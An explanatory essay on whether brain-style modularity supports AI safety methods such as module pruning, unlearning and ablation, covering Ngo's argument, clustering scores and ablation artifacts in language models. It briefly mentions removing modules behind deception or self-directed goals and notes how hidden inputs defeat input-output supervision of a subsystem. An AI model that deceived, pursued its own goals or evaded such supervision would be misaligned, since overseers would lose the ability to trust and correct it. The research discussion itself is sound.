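# Which kind of modularity interpretability, ablation and unlearning require, and whether brain evidence supplies it

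## What does it mean to call a brain or a neural network modular?

Modularity is the extent to which a system divides into parts that we can treat separately. Biologists apply the word to organs and proteins, engineers to software and machinery, neuroscientists to the brain, and computer scientists to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI.

Modularity matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because many proposed methods act on one part of a network and leave the rest alone. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behavior by its internal workings, which would be easier if its parts had clear functions. Ablation means disabling part of a network by replacing its activity or weights with zero, an average or values from another input. Unlearning removes a chosen piece of knowledge or capability from a trained model. A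 supervisor might also oversee a risky subsystem by monitoring only its inputs and outputs.

People often expect networks to have suitable parts because brains seem to have them. LessWrong's *Modularity*, a reference entry on a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, states that the more modular a system is, the better the chances of understanding it through high-level abstractions. It also describes modularity as a very broad concept. A brain can be modular in one sense but not in another, so evidence for one kind of modularity doesn't support a safety method that depends on a different kind.

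### Units, layers and the shared stream

An artificial neural network consists of many small units, which researchers also call neurons. In the plain account in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, each unit converts many numerical inputs into a single numerical output and passes it on to other units. More exactly, a unit multiplies each input x by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum:

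a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The output a is the unit's activation, which changes with the input. Designers choose the function f. One common choice, tanh, maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Another, softplus, is close to zero for strongly negative sums and keeps growing for positive ones. The choice of function affects whether single units specialise.

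A neural network's units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a pattern across units, such as "unit 4 up, unit 9 down", and may involve many of them. A set of directions spans a subspace.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back into it, so a later layer can in principle use anything that an earlier layer added. Training may lead a layer to ignore most of the stream, but nothing in the basic design isolates one function from another. In a brain, by contrast, signals need physical fibres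 to travel between regions, and many pairs of regions have no direct connection.

### Six senses of "modular"

*Anatomical modularity* is the division of a brain into regions that differ in location or tissue structure. Artificial networks have little like it because, as *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) points out, their neurons lack spatial organisation. Layers are the nearest equivalent, and a designer chooses those. Even in brains, anatomy is a loose guide to function. *Behavioral Studies Using Large-Scale Brain Networks* gives the example of the working-memory network, which can spread widely over several anatomical modules.

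*Connectivity modularity* is the division of a network into groups of units with many connections within each group and few between groups. The meaning of "connection" varies. In brain research, as *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* explains, connections in a structural network are nerve tracts between regions, while connections in a functional network represent how much the activity of two regions varies together. Two regions can therefore have a strong functional connection without a direct tract between them.

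A part shows *functional specialisation* if it responds to, or contributes to, one kind of task more than others. This is the most permissive sense of modularity, and some psychologists use it to define a module. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) proposes it as a replacement for stricter criteria. Responding and contributing can differ greatly, since a part can be reliably active during a task without affecting the outcome.

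*Causal separability* means that one can disable one function by acting on its part while other functions stay intact. The psychologist Saul Sternberg similarly defined processing modules as "separately modifiable", meaning that a change to one has no effect on the others (Kersten, 2016, *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*). Kersten cautions that Sternberg's modules are operations that take place over time, so they need not correspond to components with a location. The usual test for separability is a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function A but not function B, and damage to part B does the reverse. Saha and colleagues call it the gold standard in neuroscience, but observe that researchers mostly settle for a proxy, which is whether neurons respond more to one function than to another.

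A part is *encapsulated* if it can use only the information that reaches it through a limited, known set of inputs. This sense of modularity goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made it the core of his theory of mental modules in 1983. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) repeats, is an optical illusion in which two lines of equal length look unequal. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so whatever computes apparent length seems to have no access to what the viewer now believes.

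A *stable functional boundary* divides a system into parts whose roles stay the same across inputs, contexts and further training. Definitions of modularity rarely mention it, perhaps because people take it for granted. Some evidence from brains suggests that roles can change even in cortical columns, the small, repeated groups of neurons that look like good candidates for modules. According to *Book review of the adaptable mind*, the network in which a column takes part can influence the column's local function, and the column's contribution becomes more generic as more networks recruit it.

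### Why the senses get bundled together

It is reasonable to expect several of these properties to occur together. Fodor thought a module should handle a narrow class of inputs, be relatively isolated from other modules and have its own neural structures. *Allocating structure to function* presents these features as supporting one another. A part with its own neurons is easier to shield from the rest of the system, and a part that never needs outside information doesn't need connections to supply it.

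A definition of modularity can easily suggest that clustered wiring brings autonomy. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) calls a system modular if its subsystems have strong internal connections and weak external ones, which is connectivity modularity. The next sentence describes the modules of a typical modular system as specialised, sparsely interacting and largely autonomous. This describes only typical systems, but a reader who later learns that brain wiring forms clusters may assume that those clusters are autonomous too. That assumption matters for removing or supervising a module, which requires autonomy, but not for Salatiello's larger argument that brains can show AI designers which functions modules should specialise in.

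*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) makes a similar step in a single sentence. It moves from studies of functional connectivity to the claim that sensory, motor and cognitive subnetworks "operate largely independently", and then uses those subnetworks as a model for AI design. Functional connectivity means that activity in different regions rises and falls together. Recordings of it can identify groups of regions, but they don't show whether one group would keep working if another failed.

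"Module" can also mean a building block with no specialised function. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) describes modules as repeated copies that share one set of parameters, modelled on a cortex with uniform columns. Each copy can take on whatever skill the collective requires, so finding one would not help identify what it does.

Researchers can measure different senses of modularity separately. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) does this for a single recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself from one time step to the next. It reports one score for structural modularity, based on the weights between units, and another for functional modularity. Three separability indices measure how distinctly two groups of units respond to different inputs, connect to different outputs and correlate with those outputs. None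 of the three involves switching a group off, so in the vocabulary above they measure connectivity and specialisation but do not test causal separability.

The same confusion has already occurred in psychology. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* recounts that evolutionary psychologists used "module" to mean a mechanism with a function, but critics demanded proof that the mechanism was isolated from the rest of the mind, a standard that fits only Fodor's sense of the word. AI safety researchers risk the opposite mistake of accepting evidence of function as evidence of isolation.

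### A toy system in which the senses come apart

Suppose a small system looks at a picture of an object and names either its colour (task 1) or its shape (task 2). Part P1 is active only for task 1 and part P2 only for task 2. A third part, P3, is a dormant copy of P1 that becomes active when P1 stops. P2 keeps a record of the last shape it named, even while idle, and P1 reads that record.

P1 is active for every colour question and inactive for every shape question, so anyone who records activity will conclude that it is the colour part. In the sense of functional specialisation, that is correct. But if P1 is removed, P3 takes over and the system names colours as well as before. An experimenter who looks only at the score will wrongly infer that P1 had nothing to do with colour, and an engineer who wanted the system to lose its ability to name colours will have failed. Removing both P1 and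 P3 would work, but P3 is inactive in every recording from the intact system, so the engineer would need some other reason to suspect that it exists. Biologists use the term degeneracy for cases where different parts or systems can each produce the same function.

P1 is not encapsulated either. After P2 has named a banana shape, the stored record may bias P1 towards "yellow" when the next picture is ambiguous. A supervisor who checks only the picture going in and the colour coming out will be unable to explain some of the answers, because the record is also an input. The record also prevents P1 and P2 from being fully separate, since disabling P2 removes the shape answers and changes some of the colour answers.

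Next, suppose P1 and P2 swap roles in a new context, such as when the pictures are drawings instead of photographs, so that P1 now names shapes. All the experimenter's labels for the parts, which were correct for photographs, are now wrong. The boundary is therefore not stable, and someone who tested only photographs would have no sign of this.

If each of the three parts has dense internal connections and only a few links to the others, a map of the connections will show three clusters with or without the backup, the stored record or the swap.

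Brain wiring can be modular without the modules being encapsulated. Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2022) studied the network of connections between areas of the macaque brain, which divides into modules. A modular layout tends to keep information inside modules in other kinds of network, but they found that the macaque layout allows rapid communication both within modules and across the whole brain. Even a complete wiring map may not explain behaviour. In a review of what brain science can offer interpretability, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that researchers mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans* but still could not describe from the map how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

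### Separable functions without specialised units

P1 looks more separable than it is. The reverse also happens: functions can be separable although no unit specialises in either of them. Two units are enough to show how. Let c be a colour signal and s a shape signal, and let the units carry

h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s.

Suppose two units in a network have activations h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s, where c is a colour signal and s is a shape signal. Each unit responds to both, and later layers recover colour as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and shape as (h₁ − h₂)/2. Setting h₁ to zero damages both functions, since the colour reading becomes (c − s)/2 and the shape reading (s − c)/2. Subtracting the average of the two units from each one leaves s in the first and −s in the second, which removes the colour signal without affecting the shape signal. The two functions occupy separate subspaces, but those subspaces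 are not aligned with the individual units.

Saha and colleagues looked for this arrangement in recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the softplus function, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in networks with tanh. The researchers then disabled parts of each network and scored the results on an index of double dissociation. When they removed sets of units, the softplus network scored 0.59 and the tanh network 0.00, because damage to the task they were not targeting outweighed the selective effect. The tanh network scored 0.37 when they rotated the space of activations and removed subspaces instead, and 0.47 when they replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear transformation.

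The tasks were the same in both networks, so changing the function f was enough to make modularity vanish at the level of units, while much of it survived at the level of subspaces. This is evidence of causal separability, and it undercuts the common inference from "no specialised neurons" to "no modules". However, the search used examples of the two tasks to find the subspaces, so it requires knowing in advance which functions to separate. Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in vision models and for syntax and meaning in language models, but in those models they mainly tested whether inputs that lie close together in a subspace share the relevant property. They leave for later work whether removing one of those subspaces impairs one behaviour and spares another, so the evidence for causal separability is weaker in these models than in the small recurrent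 ones.

### Ngo's argument for module pruning

The AI researcher Richard Ngo clearly stated the inference from brains to safety methods in October 2021, in "Emergent modularity and safety", a post that LessWrong lists under modularity. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Brains and artificial neural networks have enough in common that knowledge of one is often a reasonable starting point for thinking about the other.
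2. Different parts of the brain carry out different functions. Neuroscientists have matched skills such as language use, memory consolidation and emotional response to particular regions.
3. Injuries to the brain back this up, since damage in one place can take away one ability and leave others.
4. A single artificial network may therefore develop modules in the course of training, even if no designer built them in. Ngo calls this emergent modularity.
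5. If such modules exist, the pattern of connections should probably reveal them, as it does in brains.
6. Researchers could then look for the modules behind unwanted traits, such as deception or the pursuit of goals of the system's own, and set their weights to zero. Ngo's name for this is module pruning.

Pruning would also damage abilities that people want to keep. Ngo proposes retraining the network afterwards on smaller, more trustworthy data, hoping to restore the useful abilities without bringing back the unwanted module. Ngo also suggests, as a highly speculative idea, that developers might deliberately train a system to misbehave in limited ways so that the misbehaviour collects in a module they can then remove.

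Pruning a skill from a neural network is attractive because it would require only knowing where the skill is located, without having to interpret the network. Ngo concedes that matching a skill to a region often gives little direct insight into how the skill works.

Ngo hedged the argument more than people who repeat it tend to. Ngo described the post's notion of a module as weaker than Fodor's, because the neurons in a module need not hold encapsulated information. Ngo also considered the evidence mixed on whether structural modules in artificial networks match internal functions. Researchers had found small circuits that carry out functions a person can understand, but also many neurons that fire for several unrelated reasons. Ngo thought we should be very uncertain whether advanced AI systems will have modules for the traits that matter.

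The argument relies on different senses of modularity, among the six, at different steps. Regions for language or memory concern anatomy and specialisation, while the evidence from injuries concerns causal separability in brains. The proposal for finding modules in a network relies on connectivity. Zeroing a module to remove deception requires causal separability again, but in an artificial network and for deception in particular. Retraining afterwards requires a boundary that holds under further training. The toy system meets the conditions on wiring and specialisation, yet pruning P1 from it achieves nothing. For deception, even the starting point was unsettled three years after the post, when He and colleagues listed as a research question whether a model's representations of the truth and of an intention to deceive are in particular parts or spread throughout.

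Most of the commenters criticised the first premise. Ngo had originally stated it more strongly, saying that our default should be to expect to understand large networks in roughly the ways we understand brains. One commenter asked why, since researchers can access all the parameters of an artificial network, simulate it and compute how its output would shift with a small change in each parameter, and nobody can do these things with a brain. The defence in the thread was that networks are modelled on brains, learn over time and spread their representations over very many units. Another commenter replied that networks may well resemble brains more than they resemble older learning programs, but that it doesn't follow that we will understand them in the same way, and suggested naming each specific similarity and asking what it hints at. A third found Ngo's sentence close to a tautology, because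 the qualification "except where we have reasons to think otherwise" would make it true of houses too. Ngo replaced the original premise with the weaker one but still believed the original.

Another comment points out that nearby neurons in a brain communicate faster and with fewer resources than distant ones, which may push neurons with related jobs into clusters. A standard artificial network, where every unit in one layer often connects to every unit in the next, has no such pressure. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says more generally that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all."

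This objection weakens Ngo's premise without refuting the conclusion, because costly wiring is only one of the proposed causes of modularity. Salatiello cites simulations in which changing environments produced it, and studies in which training on several tasks at once did. Costly wiring also doesn't guarantee the kind of part that pruning needs. Researchers at Cambridge trained a system on a maze task under the brain-like constraint that distant nodes are harder to connect. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms*, the nodes developed flexible roles, which is also a brain-like feature, instead of settling into one job each. The same node could encode several locations in the maze, and what it encoded varied from moment to moment.

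One commenter advised Ngo to drop the analogy and rest the case on direct evidence, since both brains and trained networks show modularity. That seems like good advice, though it still needs to be clear which kind of modularity is meant. *Selective modularity*, a later research agenda, proposes using a technique called gradient routing to train modules into networks instead of waiting for them to emerge. This approach makes the analogy with brains largely unnecessary.

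Anyone who relies on the analogy needs evidence for the sense of modularity that their use requires. Ablation, unlearning, interpretability and the oversight of subsystems may require different senses. The evidence, whether from brains or from artificial networks studied with the methods of brain science, may support only a weaker sense than a given use needs.

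## Does clustered wiring show that the clusters do separate jobs?

One step in Ngo's argument was that the pattern of connections should reveal a network's modules. Pruning a cluster found this way would work only if the cluster also did a job of its own. Researchers can measure clustering precisely, but experiments on small networks show that a network can have strongly clustered wiring with almost no division of labour between the clusters.

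### The Q score

The standard measure is a score called Q, from the network scientist Mark Newman. An analyst first assigns every unit to a group. Q is then the share of connections that stay inside groups, minus the share that would do so if someone rewired the network at random while leaving each unit with the same number of connections:

Q = (1/M) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of units i and j. M is the total number of connections, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i connects to j and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of that connection after random rewiring. The last term is 1 if the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group contribute to the sum.

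A Q of 0 means no more clustering than chance. The maximum for g groups of equal size is 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four. A Q of 0.45 therefore means near-total separation in a network with two groups but only moderate clustering in one with four.

### What brain graphs record

Brain researchers look for modules in graphs of nerve fibres and in graphs of correlated activity. In a fibre graph, the strength of a connection usually reflects how densely fibres link two regions. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* (Elimari and Lafargue, 2020) describes the effort since 2005 to compile a full map of the brain's wiring, called the connectome, for single neurons, populations of neurons and whole regions. In humans, the correlations usually come from fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity.

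Béna's doctoral thesis, *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2026), reports strong agreement among neuroscientists that the brain's physical wiring is modular, although densely connected hubs and long-range fibres cut across the clusters. Regions with correlated activity also form groups, but these groups shift with context and match the physical clusters less closely than researchers once assumed. Wiring predicts the correlations well while a person rests but much less well during a task, and it predicts them better in sensory regions than in those that support higher cognition. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) adds that a brain that has lost some of its structure can still turn sensation into action if its functional connectivity survives.

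Even a perfect match between the two graphs would not show what each cluster does, because correlated activity doesn't reveal what job is being done. Béna, drawing on a distinction by Suárez and colleagues, compares correlations in the resting brain to a machine's hum, as distinct from the work the machine does.

### Clusters in trained image classifiers

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary training produces clustered weights. They used a different score, the normalised cut, or n-cut:

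n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

For each group Xᵢ, W is the total size of the weights on connections that leave the group, and vol adds up the weights attached to each of its units. A low n-cut means strong clustering. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary. Uneven weights alone can create some clustering, so the researchers compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

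Their small networks for recognising handwritten digits were slightly more clustered than most of these copies. With 90% of the weights pruned and the networks divided into four groups, the average n-cut was 2.00, against 2.04 for the shuffled copies. Dropout, a training method that randomly silences units, lowered the networks' average to 1.84. This means that about 50% of the weight crossed group boundaries without dropout and 46% with it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced, called such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

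Larger networks gave mixed results. Those trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, were more clustered than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on a smaller set of photographs was typically no more clustered than its copies, unless training included both dropout and pruning.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could benefit from processing each half separately. In the other version both halves showed the same digit. Networks trained on sums were more clustered than the same-digit networks when each was compared with its shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. This result supports the hypothesis only weakly, and an n-cut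 can't show whether any one cluster handled the left-hand digit.

The 2020 paper also disabled the part of each cluster that lay in a given layer. Disabling some of these parts reduced accuracy more than disabling random sets of units of the same size, but many made little practical difference. A fall in overall accuracy shows that a cluster matters but not what it does, and the paper warned that it offered "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'". Later studies by Hod, Casper and colleagues measured structure and function together in trained networks. Béna interprets their results as showing that function can emerge even without modular structure.

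### Two sub-networks that need to share one bit

In a 2021 preprint, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman built clusters into a network and then measured whether the clusters came to do separate jobs.

The network consists of two recurrent sub-networks, each with 100 neurons that are all connected to one another. Each sub-network receives its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The correct answer is one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. This task is very well suited to division of labour, because each sub-network can specialise in its own digit and send its partner a single bit for odd or even.

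The experimenters varied p, the share of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the sub-networks. There are 2 × 10,000 internal connections and 2 × 10,000 × p cross-connections, so the internal share is 1/(1 + p). Random rewiring would put half of all connections inside the groups. Hence

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p).

The experimenters measure specialisation in three ways. The bottleneck measure passes each sub-network's output through a layer of only five neurons, which can carry a digit's identity but little of the image. They then retrain the final readout to see which digits it can identify. For the weight-mask measure, they search for the 5% of weights that best identify one digit and count how many lie in each sub-network. The correlation measure tracks how similar a sub-network's activity stays when one digit is fixed and the other changes. Each measure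 gives one value for the sub-network's own digit and one for its partner's, and the specialisation score is the difference between the two divided by their sum. A sub-network equally involved with both digits scores 0.

| Q | Cross-connections each way | Share of all connections that are internal | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | about 1,765 (p ≈ 0.18) | 85% | Little or none on any measure |
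| 0.40 | about 1,111 (p ≈ 0.11) | 90% | Weight-mask score begins to rise substantially |
| 0.49 | about 100 (p ≈ 0.01) | 99% | Bottleneck and correlation scores begin to rise |

At Q = 0.35, a neuron receives on average about 18 connections from the other sub-network and 100 from its own. Even at Q = 0.49, it receives one from the other sub-network, and whatever arrives can spread through its whole sub-network at the next time step. Sending one bit between the sub-networks would have been enough for the task, but training did not penalise sending more. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) gives the general condition that clustered wiring produces separate functions only if the paths that signals take over several steps also stay within the clusters.

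Béna and Goodman (2025) rebuilt the experiment in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. The modules in its main test have 25 neurons, and two of the measures are new. One is how well a separately trained network can read each digit from a module's activity, and the other is how much worse a readout becomes at naming each digit when a module is silenced. Specialisation was still weak above Q = 0.4, where these smaller networks have at most about 69 cross-connections each way, and it rose steeply only near the maximum Q. Béna's thesis reprints these results. The pattern therefore held with a different network size and different measures, but the figures 0.35 and 0.49 come from the 100-neuron networks and can't be assumed to be thresholds for brains or large models.

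In the later paper, specialisation was stronger when the modules had few neurons or few connections to each other, and when each received its own input. Strong correlation between the two digits prevented specialisation, because one digit then reveals much about the other.

Specialisation also changed within a single trial. In networks with many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, the module that normally handled the other digit started to specialise in the visible one. The wiring stayed the same throughout, so no map of it could have shown when a module's role changed.

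These are toy networks, and the measures detect only specialisation by digit. When the two modules competed to give the answer, one often largely determined it while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman concede that this is arguably a division of labour that their measures miss. So clusters may divide the work in ways that researchers haven't thought to test for, which is little help to an engineer who wants to delete a particular skill.

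### Functional groups without anatomical ones

Specialised groups can also exist without any matching anatomy. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on 20 simple cognitive tasks and gave each of 400 units a position on a square grid. They grouped the units by how much each one's activity varied in each task. After standard training, or training with a general penalty on large weights, the members of each group were scattered across the grid much as they would be by chance. This is expected, because two units in such a layer can swap places without changing the computation.

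The researchers next penalized each connection in proportion to its length and let the training procedure swap units when that shortened the wiring. Units with similar functions ended up close together, with no loss of performance. Most strong connections became local, but a second set of fairly strong ones spanned longer distances and probably linked different groups.

Liu and colleagues use "anatomical modularity" to mean a combination of location and strong coupling, but the two statistics in their main comparison measure only location. They did not compute Q or disable any group. They showed that a wiring penalty can align anatomy with functional specialisation, but not whether the groups are causally separable. They also caution that functional groups may reflect correlations in the inputs and could disappear when those correlations change.

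### Do wiring costs and richer tasks tie structure to function?

A defender of the analogy with brains can reply that every fibre in a brain uses space and energy, and that brains face much richer problems than comparing two digits. Both pressures might tie structure to function more closely in brains than in a toy network.

Some evidence supports this. *Growing Brains* shows a wiring cost having the predicted effect on location. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a brain with limited energy needs to keep most of its neurons quiet, and can do so by giving each kind of task its own neurons. The paper also cites a vision network that learned to recognise both faces and objects and split into two specialised subnetworks, although nobody had designed it to. That example shows that tasks can produce specialisation, but not that a search for densely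 connected clusters would find the specialised parts.

Béna's thesis more directly tests the effect of penalizing long connections. Béna trained sparse recurrent networks, with or without this penalty, to follow pointers across a grid and apply the right function at each step. In one set of networks with the same starting point and number of connections, modularity (Q) was 0.16 without the penalty and between 0.42 and 0.61 with it. Across the experiments, the penalty also improved accuracy on sequences longer than those in training. But when Béna disabled clusters to test what they did, the clusters in penalized networks matched particular sub-tasks hardly any better than those in networks trained without the penalty. The average differences were no more than about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

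Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Béna cites, used similar measures and found that structure and function aligned when wiring was penalized. Béna suspects that the tasks explain the disagreement, because following a pointer and transforming the data are hard to separate in the grid task. If that is right, structure and function may align less closely in richer tasks. The Cambridge maze system, whose nodes took on flexible roles under a similar penalty, fits this explanation. The brain data also fit, since wiring predicts activity least well during tasks and in the regions for higher cognition, where the reply most depends on a close match.

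The reply is stronger on scarcity, since a shortage of neurons or cross-connections did push Béna and Goodman's modules toward separate jobs. Some brain circuits, perhaps sensory ones in particular, may have few enough of both for their wiring to be a good guide to their function. That would have to be established for each circuit, and it wouldn't carry over to ordinary artificial networks, which have no penalty for long connections.

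### What an engineer can infer from a wiring map

Missing connections are the most informative part of a wiring map. If no path leads from one part of a network to another, even indirectly, the first part cannot influence the second through the network. Having few connections also limits how much can pass at each step, but the limit has to be very tight before the parts take on separate functions. On two of Béna and Goodman's measures, specialisation began to appear only when there were about a hundred connections or fewer each way. In the pruned digit classifiers, about half of the connection weight crossed group boundaries, so the wiring gives almost no assurance that the groups work independently.

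Clusters are still reasonable candidates for testing. A network of a thousand units has too many subsets to disable each one in turn, but starting with a dozen clusters is manageable. The evidence for what each cluster does must come from disabling it, which is why Saha and colleagues use ablation to decide whether a proposed division is genuine.

Failing to find clusters is weak evidence that functions are inseparable. Q and the n-cut both assign each unit to exactly one group, so neither can represent two functions that use the same units but different subspaces, as colour and shape did in the two-unit example.

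## What does an ablation assume, and what does its result show?

Ablation is the usual way to test what a candidate part contributes. The result depends on choices that experimenters often leave unstated, and on an assumption that regularly fails in language models.

### Part, replacement value and test

The experimenter first chooses a part to ablate. In a language model, this may be a layer, a neuron, a subspace, a set of weights or an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens).

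The experimenter then has to put something in the part's place. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no output value that means "nothing". Zero ablation writes in zeros. Mean ablation writes in the part's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation writes in the output that the part gave for some other input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates what zero and mean ablation remove. Let a head's output for input x be

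h(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the deviation for this input. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation removes μ as well. Later layers may have come to rely on μ as a constant offset, in which case zeroing the head damages them even if the head carried no information about the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason.

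*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with whichever constant leaves the model with the lowest error. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from a randomly drawn value must come from the misleading value, not from lost information.

Finally, the experimenter compares the damaged network with the intact one on the target task and on other tasks that the damage should not affect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the choice of metric, such as probability or accuracy, among the things that can change the outcome.

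The replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. When *Through the Looking Glass* tests the removal of a component, the results with the three common values agree to within seven percentage points. In the reverse test, which keeps only the circuit (the parts thought to produce a prediction) and replaces everything else, the prediction survives in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The figure is higher with zeros because they also delete every component that suppressed the prediction. For damage to weights, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that zeros have almost the same effect as the average of the whole weight matrix, which is tiny compared with the weights it replaces.

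### The rest of the network has to work as before

A drop in performance reveals what a part did only if the ablation removes that part's contribution and leaves everything else working as it did. Neuropsychologists make the same inference from brain damage and call this assumption subtractivity. In an artificial network, the other weights stay the same, but later components receive different inputs and may behave differently. The inference goes wrong if those inputs are unlike anything the network normally produces, if other parts compensate for the loss, or if the chosen part contributes to several functions.

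### Unnatural activity

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation can create patterns of activity that no input could cause. The model never encountered such patterns in training, so it may respond erratically. A task might fail because later layers receive these abnormal patterns, even though the ablated part had little to do with the task.

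Rushing and Nanda's clearest example involves normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Among the tokens for which one head in a small model mattered most, amplification occurred for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even though the head itself had been raising that score. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

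Even a moderate replacement value can do something other than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge statements true or false. They paired each statement with one of the opposite kind and compared a neuron's activity on the two. If a is the activity for the statement under test, a′ the activity for its partner, and m the midpoint between them, then replacing a with a value v gives a "dose" of

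λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement.

An experimenter who reports ablating a neuron may have reversed its signal, strengthened it or only halved it. Suppose the neuron's activity is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner, so that m is 4. Zeroing the neuron during the true statement gives a dose of λ = 2(4 − 0)/(3 − 5) = −4, which pushes strongly towards "false". Zeroing it during the false statement gives a dose of +4, which makes the existing signal four times as strong. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4.5, mean ablation during the true statement gives a dose of 0.5, which removes only half the signal.

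### Parts that make up for the loss

Researchers first noticed compensation in GPT-2 small, an early language model, while studying how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help to write "Mary" as the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the name movers and these eight backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

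McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated whole layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late components that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so the earlier suggestion that models learn to compensate because of dropout cannot explain this result. McGrath and colleagues therefore caution against treating a part as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

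Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. Compensation for a removed head was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes a model did better without the head. They attributed up to about 30% of the compensation, on average, to normalisation, which is not a backup mechanism.

Some of what looks like repair happens without any other component replacing the removed one. Suppose component P adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7. Removing P also removes N's subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3. This correctly measures P's net contribution, but an experimenter who expected a fall of 1.0 might conclude that the network had repaired most of the damage. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that oppose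 earlier components in this way, and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition explains much more. In four models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They set those neurons to a range of levels and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, most of them neurons. For 68 of these, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the level, and 52 of the 68 moved against the signal. A backup that switches on after a failure should show a threshold instead. They conclude that the couplings are already at work in the intact model and that ablation only releases them. The evidence comes mainly from one task, read at a single token, and from directions chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity, but the same pattern held for seven of the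 ten heads they could test in the name task.

This opposition seems common in ordinary processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. To test whether one layer was responding to the other, they scaled the previous layer's output up or down before the next layer read it, and the correction grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often began to write in the same direction as the missing output. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state it never normally enters. Still, the result is direct evidence that the rest of the network doesn't carry on as before when a layer's output is removed.

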